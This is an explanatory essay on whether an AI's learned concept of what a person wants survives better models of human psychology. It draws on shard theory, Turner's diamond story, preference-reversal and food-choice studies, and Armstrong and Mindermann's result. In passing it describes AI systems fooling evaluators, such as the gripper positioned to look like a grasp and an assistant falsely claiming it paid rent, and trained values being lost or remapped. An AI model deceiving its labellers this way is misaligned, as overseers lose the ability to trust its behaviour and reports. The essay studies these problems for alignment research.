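# Whether an AI's learned concept of what people want survives better models of human psychology

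## What does it mean for an AI to value what a person wants?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the ends people intend for them. One long-standing idea is to build a system that cares about what a person wants and learns the details itself. This idea depends heavily on what "wants" means. A system that learns from ordinary human writing will probably pick up the everyday notion that a person simply has wants, which other people can discover. Psychology complicates that notion, because people's preferences contradict one another, vary with the setting and seem to come from several competing brain systems. A capable enough AI will learn this too, and its care for what the person wants will then rest on a notion that no longer matches its understanding of people.

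Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant each morning to keep her from eating cake that evening, then asks it for cake each evening. She means it both times. If the assistant values what Ana wants, how it responds in the evening depends on what it internally represents as "what Ana wants".

### Reward, prediction and caring

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and occasionally receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over the long run. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how these terms apply to a chatbot. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. When the training uses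 human feedback, the reward usually comes from another model, which has learned to predict human judgements and usually scores whole responses.

One common family of algorithms, policy gradients, changes the agent's internal parameters after each action by an amount proportional to R · ∇ log π(a | s). π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more probable, and R is the reward that followed. High reward makes the preceding choices more likely, and negative reward makes them less likely. The reward appears only in this update, and nothing in the formula gives the agent a representation of reward, let alone a desire for it. People can therefore know exactly what the trainers rewarded and still not know what the agent cares about.

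For some tasks the reward itself is easy to get right, because a program can check a sum or run a test. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy named training against automatically verifiable rewards, such as maths and code puzzles, as that year's major new stage in building language models. These rewards don't cover questions like whether Ana wanted cake, which no program can check.

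Predicting what a person wants is different from caring whether they get it. An agent's world model is the part that predicts what will happen, together with the concepts it predicts with. Its ontology is the set of things and states that the world model treats as existing. A chess program's ontology contains pieces and squares, and a household assistant's contains people, rooms, appointments and cakes. A value is a lasting disposition to choose plans according to whether they bring something about. A con man has an excellent model of what his victim wants but no wish for the victim to get it. Similarly, an assistant could have a detailed want-concept, meaning a learned internal representation of what Ana wants, and use it only to predict what she will type next.

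The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on whether AI motivations will be too alien to be safe, grants that a system can know what "helpfulness" or "honesty" means without being motivated to be helpful or honest. But he thinks it matters that models learn such concepts early. They learn them in pretraining, while learning to predict vast amounts of human text, before anyone trains them to behave well. Because the concepts are already there when reward begins to shape a model's motivations, those motivations are more likely to form around them. Part of his evidence is that current models behave fairly well on inputs somewhat outside their training, which is encouraging, although good behaviour can come from more than one kind of motive.

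### Shards

Shard theory, which began as a theory of people, is an attempt to explain how reward turns concepts into things an agent cares about. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, credits the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner and illustrates it with a friend's smile. When someone sees the friend smile, their brain's reward centre activates. The brain then attributes the reward to the thoughts that led up to the smile, perhaps the decision to spend time with the friend or the idea of telling a joke, and those thoughts gain influence in similar circumstances later. This forms a shard, which is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts and that past reward has strengthened.

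What a person wants can depend heavily on context. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, gives the example of wanting pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. Ana may similarly want cake only when she is in the same room as one.

An agent has many shards, and the active ones "bid" for plans, meaning that each raises or lowers the probability that the agent will carry out a plan. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses of the theory, including that shards generally care about concepts in the agent's world model rather than sensory experience or maximal reward. If so, a network values what Ana wants when its world model contains a concept of what she wants, and a shard takes that concept as input and raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will satisfy it.

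The theory explains little about how reflexes (there is juice, so grab it) develop into shards that plan and even bargain with each other. Turner has agreed that this is a substantial gap.

### The diamond story

In 2022 Turner applied the theory in a training story, a step-by-step account of what a training process would produce and why. The goal was an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Turner used diamonds in place of human values because they are much simpler. He even allowed the AI to kill everyone in the story, since the question was only whether trainers can give an AI a value they intended. He says that none of this happened and that he made up many of the details.

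The AI first pretrains on a large dataset that contains more diamonds than usual, and forms a world model that includes a concept of diamond. It then learns to move about by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. After that, it receives reward for going near a diamond. Since the network already has a diamond concept, "if diamond seen, then move towards it" is a small change, and Turner expects the updates to push roughly in that direction.

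Roughly speaking, an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond would earn the same reward by following the rule "go to gems", "go to shiny objects" or "go to objects". To rule these out, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, or a small object that isn't a diamond, and penalise the AI for approaching it. If the trainers can read the network's internal features, they can also build scenes in which only the diamond feature separates good approaches from bad ones. All this happens early, before the AI knows anything about its own training, so it can't yet fake the right behaviour for some other reason. The trainers then set harder tasks, from simulated chess to real mazes, each ending with a diamond and a reward. They also offer gambles, penalising the AI for choosing two certain diamonds and rewarding it for choosing a 50% chance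 of five, which makes it care more about the number of diamonds.

Turner considers the result a value about diamonds because of how the AI makes its decision. The AI approaches because its world model represents a diamond nearby, and the more strongly the model represents one, the more strongly the AI is drawn to approach. He adds that nobody has to define "diamond" exactly, because the AI will use typical examples to guide its decisions.

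### From diamonds to Ana

Now put "what Ana wants" where the diamond was. Pretraining will supply some such concept, since human writing is full of people wanting things. But what are the sapphires and the white shiny objects? They are what Ana says, what she approves of, what makes her smile, and what a labeller (someone whose job is to judge the assistant's conduct) marks as wanted. On an ordinary day these all agree with what she wants, and a thousand ordinary days do nothing to pull them apart. The contrast cases would have to look more like this:

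| What the assistant does | Ana wants it | She asked for it | She approves afterwards | She smiles | A labeller marks it as wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the tea she asked for | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carries her boxes after she says "don't bother" | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Books the dental appointment she dreads | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tells a joke while she is trying to work | no | no | no | yes | yes |
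| Claims falsely that it has paid her rent | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Follows to the letter an instruction she misworded | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Reward has to match the "Ana wants it" column wherever that column differs from the others, which is sometimes manageable. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on an old Lisp computer, DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), that tried to work out what the user had intended by a faulty command. It worked surprisingly often, but a mistyped command has few sensible readings, and the user can see at once whether the computer chose the right one.

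To fill in the "Ana wants it" column, trainers rely almost entirely on the other columns: her words, her reactions or somebody's judgement. Diamonds are easier to label, because the trainers know which stone they put in the room and can send it to a laboratory if they have doubts. They can also score the rent case with confidence, because someone can look at the bank account. The cake is harder to score because they have no such check. Ana asks for it at eight in the evening, approves when it comes and smiles, but is sorry the next morning, so the evening's evidence gives "yes" and the morning's gives "no".

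Reading the network's internals doesn't get around this. Trainers can find the diamond feature by showing the AI diamonds and seeing what activates. But to find the want feature, they would need a set of things that Ana definitely wanted, including in the awkward cases, and they don't have one.

Unlike a sapphire, Ana also reacts to what the assistant does. The assistant can charm her into smiling, talk her into approving, or influence what she asks for tomorrow, and a careless reward scheme reinforces all of these. So the contrast cases have to include ones where the assistant tampers with the evidence of what she wants, like the false claim about the rent, and the trainers have to keep inventing new ones as the assistant gets better at fooling them.

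Turner acknowledges that replacing human values with diamonds was a real simplification. He expects such stories to be harder to tell for human values, but still possible and not "fundamentally and unstoppably harder". He may be right, but the diamond story contains no contrast cases for people, and most of the difficulty seems to come from those cases.

### A crowd of proxies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, thought the plan would go wrong even for diamonds. He argued that training would give the AI many subgoals close to the intended one, such as glittering things, stones cut in stylised ways, or being near diamonds when the point was for diamonds to exist. Any training demanding enough to make the AI intelligent would add more goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. The AI would then reflect on its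 motives and resolve the conflicts among them, and Soares saw no reason to think the diamond motive would prevail. The stronger motive doesn't always win. For example, someone who loves mocking the other side but feels faintly uneasy about it may, on reflection, act on the unease.

Turner accepted much of this. He replied that bad proxies were one of his main worries, although he thought fairly simple measures would plausibly deal with them. But he asked why the AI would value glittering things instead of diamonds when it could value both. He also argued that if the diamond-shard is strong when the AI begins to reflect, the AI will judge any proposed new goals partly by the diamonds they lead to, and will reject goals that lead to none. He conceded that this needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave.

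The reply works better for diamonds than for Ana. Turner wants lots of diamonds, and an AI that spends half its effort on glittering glass may still make lots. But an assistant that values both what Ana wants and her smile has two motives that can conflict every evening over the same slice of cake. Which motive prevails depends on their relative strength, and Soares and Turner argue about what training would do without giving any measurements.

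Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares later restated the worry through evolution in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer, because developers push a system until it produces the behaviour they want without knowing which internal structures produce it. Natural selection shaped people in the same way, and many people like junk food even though it is bad for them. Carlsmith answers that selection could not have pointed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept, whereas an AI has concepts like helpfulness from an early stage. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it helps in Ana's case only if the AI's early concept of what people want is a good one, and findings in psychology cast doubt on the everyday notion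 of wanting.

### Learning the labeller

Readers of the diamond story raised another problem, which is that the people who give the rewards make systematic mistakes. Suppose the trainers sometimes reward the AI for approaching a fake diamond that has fooled them. A shard that responds to diamonds and a shard that responds to whatever looks like a diamond to these trainers will earn the same reward almost everywhere, but the second will earn more where they differ. With enough training, it will dominate. The AI doesn't have to understand the whole labelling process, since one simple and regular error is enough. For example, in an early experiment with human feedback, an AI learned to hold a robotic gripper in front of a ball so that it looked to the human judges like a grasp.

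Turner answers that when reinforcement learning starts, the AI already has a diamond concept and has never seen its trainers at work, so the updates will use that concept. He also expected rewards for fakes to be few compared with all the games and mazes containing diamonds, which would keep the mistaken shard weak. Critics replied that "real diamonds, plus fakes good enough to fool most people" is also a natural category, since both end up in the same jewellery.

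The timing is much less reassuring in Ana's case. If a model is trained on a large share of human writing, its training data includes customer surveys, performance reviews, flattery, and employees telling their boss what the boss wants to hear. The model very plausibly has a concept of what an evaluator will like before it receives any reward, and that concept seems no more complicated than the concept of what Ana wants. The errors will also be regular, because a labeller who sees only the evening's conversation will mark the cake as wanted every time.

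### What could happen to the value

These objections make success look hard but not impossible. Suppose the training works, and Ana's assistant has a strong shard that takes "what Ana wants" as its input. For some time the assistant serves her well. As it keeps learning, its world model comes to predict her resolve at breakfast, her craving at eight, and how much it matters whether the cake is on the counter or in a cupboard. At some point the model may no longer use the single concept "what Ana wants" to make these predictions. It may instead use several other concepts that imply different things about whether she wants cake.

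The assistant is then in an ontological crisis, because its goal is defined in terms of an ontology it has since replaced. What happens to the value?

The AI's value may undergo remapping, which means it attaches to whatever in the new ontology best replaces the old concept. Each possible replacement is a successor concept. In Ana's case, the candidates include her morning plan and her evening craving. The assistant will withhold the cake if its value moves to the plan and serve it if its value moves to the craving, so knowing only that the value "was remapped" gives us little basis for predicting what the assistant will do at eight o'clock.

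The assistant may instead use the new psychology to predict what people will do but keep choosing its own actions by the old, crude concept of what they want, much as a sailor who knows the earth turns still plans his day around sunrise. Its decision about the cake then depends on which cues the old concept responds to most, and a direct request is probably among them.

The value may also be lost, meaning that nothing in the new ontology takes over its influence on the assistant's choices. The assistant can predict to the minute when Ana will make each of her two requests, but it doesn't favor or reject any plan because of what she wants. It might not look broken, because its other shards, perhaps one for doing what the latest message asks and one for winning approval, may well lead it to give Ana cake.

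Watching the assistant serve cake at eight on a normal evening therefore won't show which of these outcomes has occurred, since all of them are compatible with it. It is more informative to watch an evening when nobody asks for cake. Ana is away, the grocery order is due, and the assistant has to decide by itself whether to include cake. If it now values her morning plan, it leaves the cake off. If it no longer values what she wants, her wants give it no reason to choose either way. The outcomes can also mix, because shards depend on context. One assistant might keep the crude concept in casual conversation and use a successor concept when it plans her month.

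Turner saw a version of the problem even for diamonds. His story ends with a list of open questions, including how to avoid a "catastrophic ontological shift" when the AI makes a jump in its ability to think about itself. In his example, an AI takes itself for a robot with a body and then realises that it runs on machines spread across a server farm. Turner left open what being near a diamond would mean for such an AI and whether the values that depend on nearness would still activate, though he expected more thinking to resolve this. The worry has stayed in the literature, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* lists ontological crises among the main challenges for an AI whose desires get too little shaping from training. In the server-farm case, at least, the AI changes its picture of itself and not its concept of a diamond, whereas Ana's assistant, when it learns psychology,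 revises its concept of the thing it was supposed to value.

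## What do better models of psychology do to the simple idea of a want?

When Ana's neighbour says that Ana wants cake, he means that she will probably eat some and that she will go on wanting it for a while. He expects her to show the same preference whether he asks "cake or fruit?" or "how much would you pay for that cake?" He also assumes that the want belongs to Ana as a whole, and that whatever draws her to the cake will also make her enjoy it. He knows that people give in to temptation and buy clothes they never wear, but he treats these cases as exceptions. At first, Ana's assistant probably does the same.

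If the exceptions are rare, the assistant can keep the concept and remember the odd cases. So it matters how often these expectations fail, and how badly.

### Two ways of asking

Some of the clearest failures of the simple idea of a want appear when researchers change the question they ask. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

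The two psychologists suspected that people who choose between bets look mostly at the odds, while people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually too little. If so, someone could choose the safe bet and still put a higher price on the long shot. This is a preference reversal, in which a person's preference between two options flips when only the way of asking changes.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had picked the safe bet, 127 students (73%) set a higher price on the long shot. Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 students never set a higher price on the safe bet after picking the long shot. Indifference doesn't explain the result either, because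 students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a stricter version with 14 students, a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student made every decision three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. Students who had chosen the safe bet still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, down from 83% in the first experiment.

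In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic then found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, reports that for one typical pair of bets there, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records Lichtenstein questioning a student about a contradiction in his preferences. He had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but finally priced the long shot at 550. She walked him through a series of trades in which he buys the long shot from her for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet he prefers, and sells her the safe bet for 401. He ends up with no bet and 149 fewer points, and she can repeat the cycle, which is known as a money pump.

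The student laughed and saw the point, but he didn't know what to change. He said lowering his price for the long shot to 399 would only make him look rational, because he wouldn't sell it for that. He also wouldn't be happier playing the long shot. An observer who knew him better would only become more certain of both answers.

### The economists' attempt

Economists had good reason to hope the effect would go away, since their standard theory assumes that people have one ranking of their options, which any fair method of asking will uncover. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result as it applied to economics. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly when they know psychologists are running the experiment. The reversals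 persisted even when they offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions.

Later economists raised the stakes further. One put the money at risk on a desk in front of each participant, which made reversals less frequent, though they remained common. Two groups eventually eliminated them in markets where people made the same trades repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for any inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent when inconsistency keeps costing them money. But this doesn't show that they had a consistent ranking before the training, and Ana gets no such training about cake.

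Preference reversals also occur outside gambling. In an experiment on delayed payments in *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people chose the smaller, sooner sum 74% of the time but priced it higher only 31% of the time. Attention seems to be part of the cause. The eye-tracking experiment in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* (2012) linked reversals to changes in which features of a bet people looked at. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week of cinema tickets, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, presumably because people can't price a dinner as readily as a sum of money.

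The size of the effect also varies widely between experiments. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2024) tested 325 people in Madrid and Montpellier on three pairs of bets each. Participants reversed in the predicted direction in 17% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 7%. Two thirds of them never made the predicted reversal, and 14 people accounted for a quarter of those reversals. The comparable figure from the first experiment, in 1971, is about 42%. Part of the gap may come from letting people declare indifference, which allowed them to avoid contradicting themselves. But one group kept a written record of its answers, and it reversed slightly more often than the group without one. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no more consistent than the rest.

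### Preferences made to order

Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it, which is a bolder claim than that they report their preferences badly. He quoted an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the research best fit the third umpire's view.

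Some of his evidence concerns public decisions. Researchers described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, then put a price on each. They tended to choose cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of respondents did both. People seem to look for a reason they could defend when they choose, and "clean air matters more" is an easy one to give.

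Slovic is describing choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Ana doesn't construct her preference for tea each morning, but if the assistant asks whether she would accept a longer commute to get a garden, it may be helping to produce her answer. Slovic reports a similar worry about doctors from the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, a doctor who leaves the decision to the patient is still shaping it.

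People tend to shift their preferences while making up their minds, but these shifts may not last. Simon (2008) found that they had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This supports Slovic, since people apparently adjust their preferences to suit the decision in front of them. It also counts against the most extreme version of his view, because the preferences returned to a more durable baseline.

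### As the cake comes nearer

Ana's trouble is mostly dynamic inconsistency, which means making one choice in advance and another when the moment arrives, although the options are the same and nothing relevant has changed. The strongest test with food is *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020). In this study, 389 customers of grocery shops in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles signed up for free home delivery without knowing that they were in an experiment. Each customer ordered from a list of 20 foods for delivery a week later. The delivery person brought the order and, as a surprise, some other foods, and offered up to four swaps. Every combination on offer at the door had also been available the week before.

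At the door, 46% of customers swapped something. Their new baskets contained significantly fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Sadoff and colleagues found this in Chicago, then repeated the experiment in Los Angeles with the same result.

In later weeks, customers could give up the chance to swap, which is much like what Ana asks for every morning. Overall, 53% accepted, but those who had swapped earlier were less likely to accept (44%) than those who had stuck to their orders (60%). The people with the most to gain from giving up the chance may not have known it, unlike Ana, who knows exactly what she will ask for at eight.

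*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) had 73 diners at a Bavarian college canteen choose lunches a week ahead and again on the day. Unlike the delivery study, it found no overall change in how healthy the meals were. The diners switched towards less healthy main dishes on the day, but made up for it with healthier desserts. The canteen test was stricter in one way, since the diners ate their food straight away, while the delivery customers ate most of theirs over about three days. But it was also much smaller, and the diners knew that researchers were watching. Together the two studies suggest that food preferences often shift as the moment approaches, though looking only at single dishes may exaggerate how much the meal changes.

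Danzer and Zeidler also had their diners divide money between earlier and later dates. People who were inconsistent about food weren't especially inconsistent about money. Other researchers have found a link between people's choices about money and their choices about snacks, so this isn't settled. But the assistant shouldn't assume it can measure Ana's "impatience" from her savings account and apply the result to the cake.

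### More than one controller

One influential explanation for why people plan one thing and do another is that the brain has more than one way of choosing actions. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a precise version of this idea in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005).

A habitual controller stores a number for each action and adjusts it after each reward:

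Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward that followed, and α sets how fast the number changes. A model-based controller works out the value afresh by looking ahead:

Q(a) = Σ P(s | a) V(s)

P(s | a) is the chance that the action leads to outcome s, and V(s) is what that outcome is worth now. Suppose the cake makes Ana ill. V(cake) drops, so the model-based controller's value for opening the cupboard drops at once. The habitual controller's value stays high until she has opened the cupboard several more times and regretted it. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain computes both values and relies on whichever is less uncertain.

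Experiments with rats show the difference. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food repellent by pairing it with illness, and then lets the rat press the lever again without delivering any food. Rats press much less if their training was moderate, but after very long training they tend to keep pressing for food they would no longer eat.

Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task to look for the same mixture in people, and reported it in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). Each round starts with a choice between two symbols. One symbol leads to screen A 70% of the time and to screen B 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On the second screen the player chooses again and may win money, with odds that drift slowly. Habit and planning lead to different choices after a rare transition ends in a win. If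 a purely habitual player picks the symbol that usually leads to A, but lands on B and wins, they will pick the same symbol again because it led to a win. A player who looks ahead will switch to the other symbol, because it usually leads to B, where the money was. The 17 participants' choices showed a mix of both patterns.

The human evidence is too weak to conclude that Ana has a separate planner and habit system, one behind each request. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave people a clearer explanation of the game, and almost all of the apparent habit disappeared. Some of what looked like a second controller may have been confusion about the rules. Ana's evening request also isn't obviously a habit, because she can plan to get cake, for instance by asking an assistant to bring it.

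People's behavior can also fail to match what they want without any long training. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children see one tray with five treats and one with two, and get the treats from the tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five and get the two, even though they understand the rule. Someone who inferred what the children want from their pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

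### Wanting without liking

The neighbour also assumed that Ana is drawn to the cake by what she will enjoy about it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated wanting from liking. As Sotala explains, liking is close to how good something tastes, and wanting is closer to appetite or craving.

Rats can't report how much they like something, so Berridge and colleagues filmed their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, as human babies do. In a 1998 review, Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions that drive reward-seeking. These rats would have starved beside food, but they licked their lips as much as ever when an experimenter put sugar water in their mouths. Susana Peciña and colleagues reported the reverse case in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*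 (2003). Mice with extra dopamine ran faster towards something sweet, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they got it.

An animal can even want something it has only experienced as unpleasant. Rats normally recoil from intensely salty water, but Sotala cites an experiment in which salt-deprived rats started to want it before they had tasted it in that state.

Most of this evidence comes from rodents with altered brains, and a rat's facial expression is indirect evidence of its pleasure. In healthy people, wanting and liking usually go together, which is presumably why one word has served for both. They seem to separate most clearly in addiction, where people describe craving a drug they no longer enjoy. Ana may well enjoy her cake, but her asking for it at eight is evidence that she wants it. The assistant would need other evidence, such as what she says while eating it, to know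 whether she likes it.

### How much of this replicates?

Psychologists have had to withdraw many claims since about 2011, so an assistant that believed every paper it had read would have a bad model of Ana. The most useful check is for many laboratories to run the same experiment to a common plan.

Findings about the wording of questions have replicated fairly well. Richard Klein and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), retested 13 findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and replicated ten. Arbitrary starting numbers influenced people's estimates more than in the original work. Describing an outcome as lives saved or as lives lost still had an effect, but it was about half its original size. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues, in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), tested a set of classic choices between gambles in 19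 countries and reproduced 94% of the patterns, though often more weakly.

Other findings have held up poorly. A popular explanation of evenings like Ana's was that self-control uses up a limited supply, so that by eight o'clock she has little left. Martin Hagger and colleagues tested this in 23 laboratories in 2016 and found an effect close to zero, and a later project with 36 laboratories found one hardly larger. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues reported that four laboratories had tried to produce habits in people with extra training, as experimenters do with rats, and found no overall effect.

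Many separate teams, including some hostile to the idea, have found preference reversals over half a century, though the size of the effect has varied widely. The work on wanting and liking is consistent, but much of it comes from a small group of laboratories.

The experiments also make people look less consistent than they are in ordinary life. Lichtenstein and Slovic picked bets of nearly equal value because those were the most likely to produce reversals. Nobody expects a student to reverse a preference for winning $400 over winning $4. Even under conditions chosen to catch inconsistency, more than half of the delivery customers changed nothing at the door. Renato Frey and colleagues, in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of their attitude to risk. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking agreed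 with one another and held fairly steady over six months. Their behaviour in laboratory gambles did neither, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the gambles themselves.

### Blurred, split or missing

For the assistant, the question is what all this does to "what Ana wants", and the answer depends on the want.

Sometimes the findings show only that the concept has vague edges and that any single measurement is slightly off. The concept still refers to one thing. For example, Ana prefers tea to coffee, though less so on cold days or when someone has just praised the coffee. The short-lived shifts that Simon measured are like this, as are most effects of wording on familiar choices. The assistant can keep the concept and be less certain when options are nearly tied. More observation will help, because the errors average out.

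More observation doesn't settle whether Ana wants the cake. After a thousand days, the assistant will be more confident both that she opposes cake in the morning and that she asks for it at night. The concept of a want has split into several things, each steady enough to predict, and we use one word for them because they usually agree. The distinction between wanting and liking splits the concept in the same way, and so does the distinction between habit and planning, to whatever extent people turn out to have both.

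In other cases there may be nothing for the concept to refer to. If Ana has never thought about trading a garden for a longer commute, and her answer would depend on whether the assistant asked her to choose or to name a price, then before it asks there may be no fact about which she wants more. This is the hardest claim to establish, because every experiment has to ask people something, and a sceptic can always say that a true preference exists and that one way of asking distorts it. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced nearly two thirds of reversals to people pricing the long shot higher than their own choices implied. This looks like such a distortion, but Slovic warns that the mismatch doesn't make the choices the true preference.

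The student with the two bets shows how close splitting and absence can be. He had a firm habit of choosing one bet and a fairly firm habit of pricing the other higher, so an assistant could predict both answers. But half an hour of patient questioning revealed no overall preference that held however he was asked.

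## Can a fuller model of a person reveal what the person wants?

Suppose the assistant's model of Ana becomes perfect. It predicts every request she will make, whatever her mood and whatever cake is on the counter, and everything she would say if asked about those requests. Such a model seems bound to contain what she wants, so the assistant would only have to find it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that inferring what a person wants would be hard even with a full model of their behavior. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered the problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

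People want AI systems to do better than they do themselves, so an assistant has to know which of Ana's actions are mistakes. The table doesn't show this. It would be enough if the assistant only had to act as Ana would, in which case it would order the cake at eight o'clock. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't help here because the table's predictions are already perfect. That is why Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair".

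A crude model of human error is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where a person wants to get from one place to another and sometimes turns the wheel too far. Christiano doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. He thought cognitive science might answer the question of what a person wants, but was much more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined".

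### Four readings of the cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

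Treat each of Ana's requests as a separate choice between "no cake" and "cake". At least four pairs then fit her exactly:

| Reading | Morning reward (no cake, cake) | Evening reward (no cake, cake) | How the planner chooses | What the reward favours at eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing wants | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher score | Cake |
| Evening craving | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Adds 2 to cake in the evening, then takes the higher score | No cake |
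| Morning guilt | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Adds 2 to no cake in the morning, then takes the higher score | Cake |
| Backwards Ana | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower score | No cake |

On the craving reading, for example, cake scores 0 + 2 in the evening, which beats the 1 for no cake. All four readings predict both requests, but they differ on what would serve her. Most people would probably say that the craving was the problem. But if Ana were recovering from an eating disorder, her friends might well say that the guilt was the problem, even though her two requests would be the same.

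Watching Ana in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and simply output the behaviour. Ana's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out that she wants above all to eat gravel and is very bad at getting it.

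Misjudging what a person wants can lead to high regret, which is the gap between the most reward an agent could have collected and what it actually collects. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Ana's behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function, since every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with some planner.

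### The simplest explanation

The obvious reply is that the assistant should choose the simplest pair. Scientists routinely make a similar choice when they fit a simple curve to a set of points, though infinitely many curves pass through them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Given a pair that fits Ana, a program can compute her behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits her can be much simpler than her behaviour. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than her behaviour. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything, so that Ana wants nothing. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so that she never makes a mistake.

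In the table's "changing wants" reading, Ana is infallible in this way, but only about cake. That sounds sensible for one pair of requests, but if she were infallible about everything, she would have wanted to miss every train she missed.

A sensible pair has to contain more, because it has to specify which influences count as biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her behaviour doesn't determine these choices, and they cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. It's the weakest part, because it can't be proved without a formal definition of "sensible", which nobody has. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the sensible pair short.

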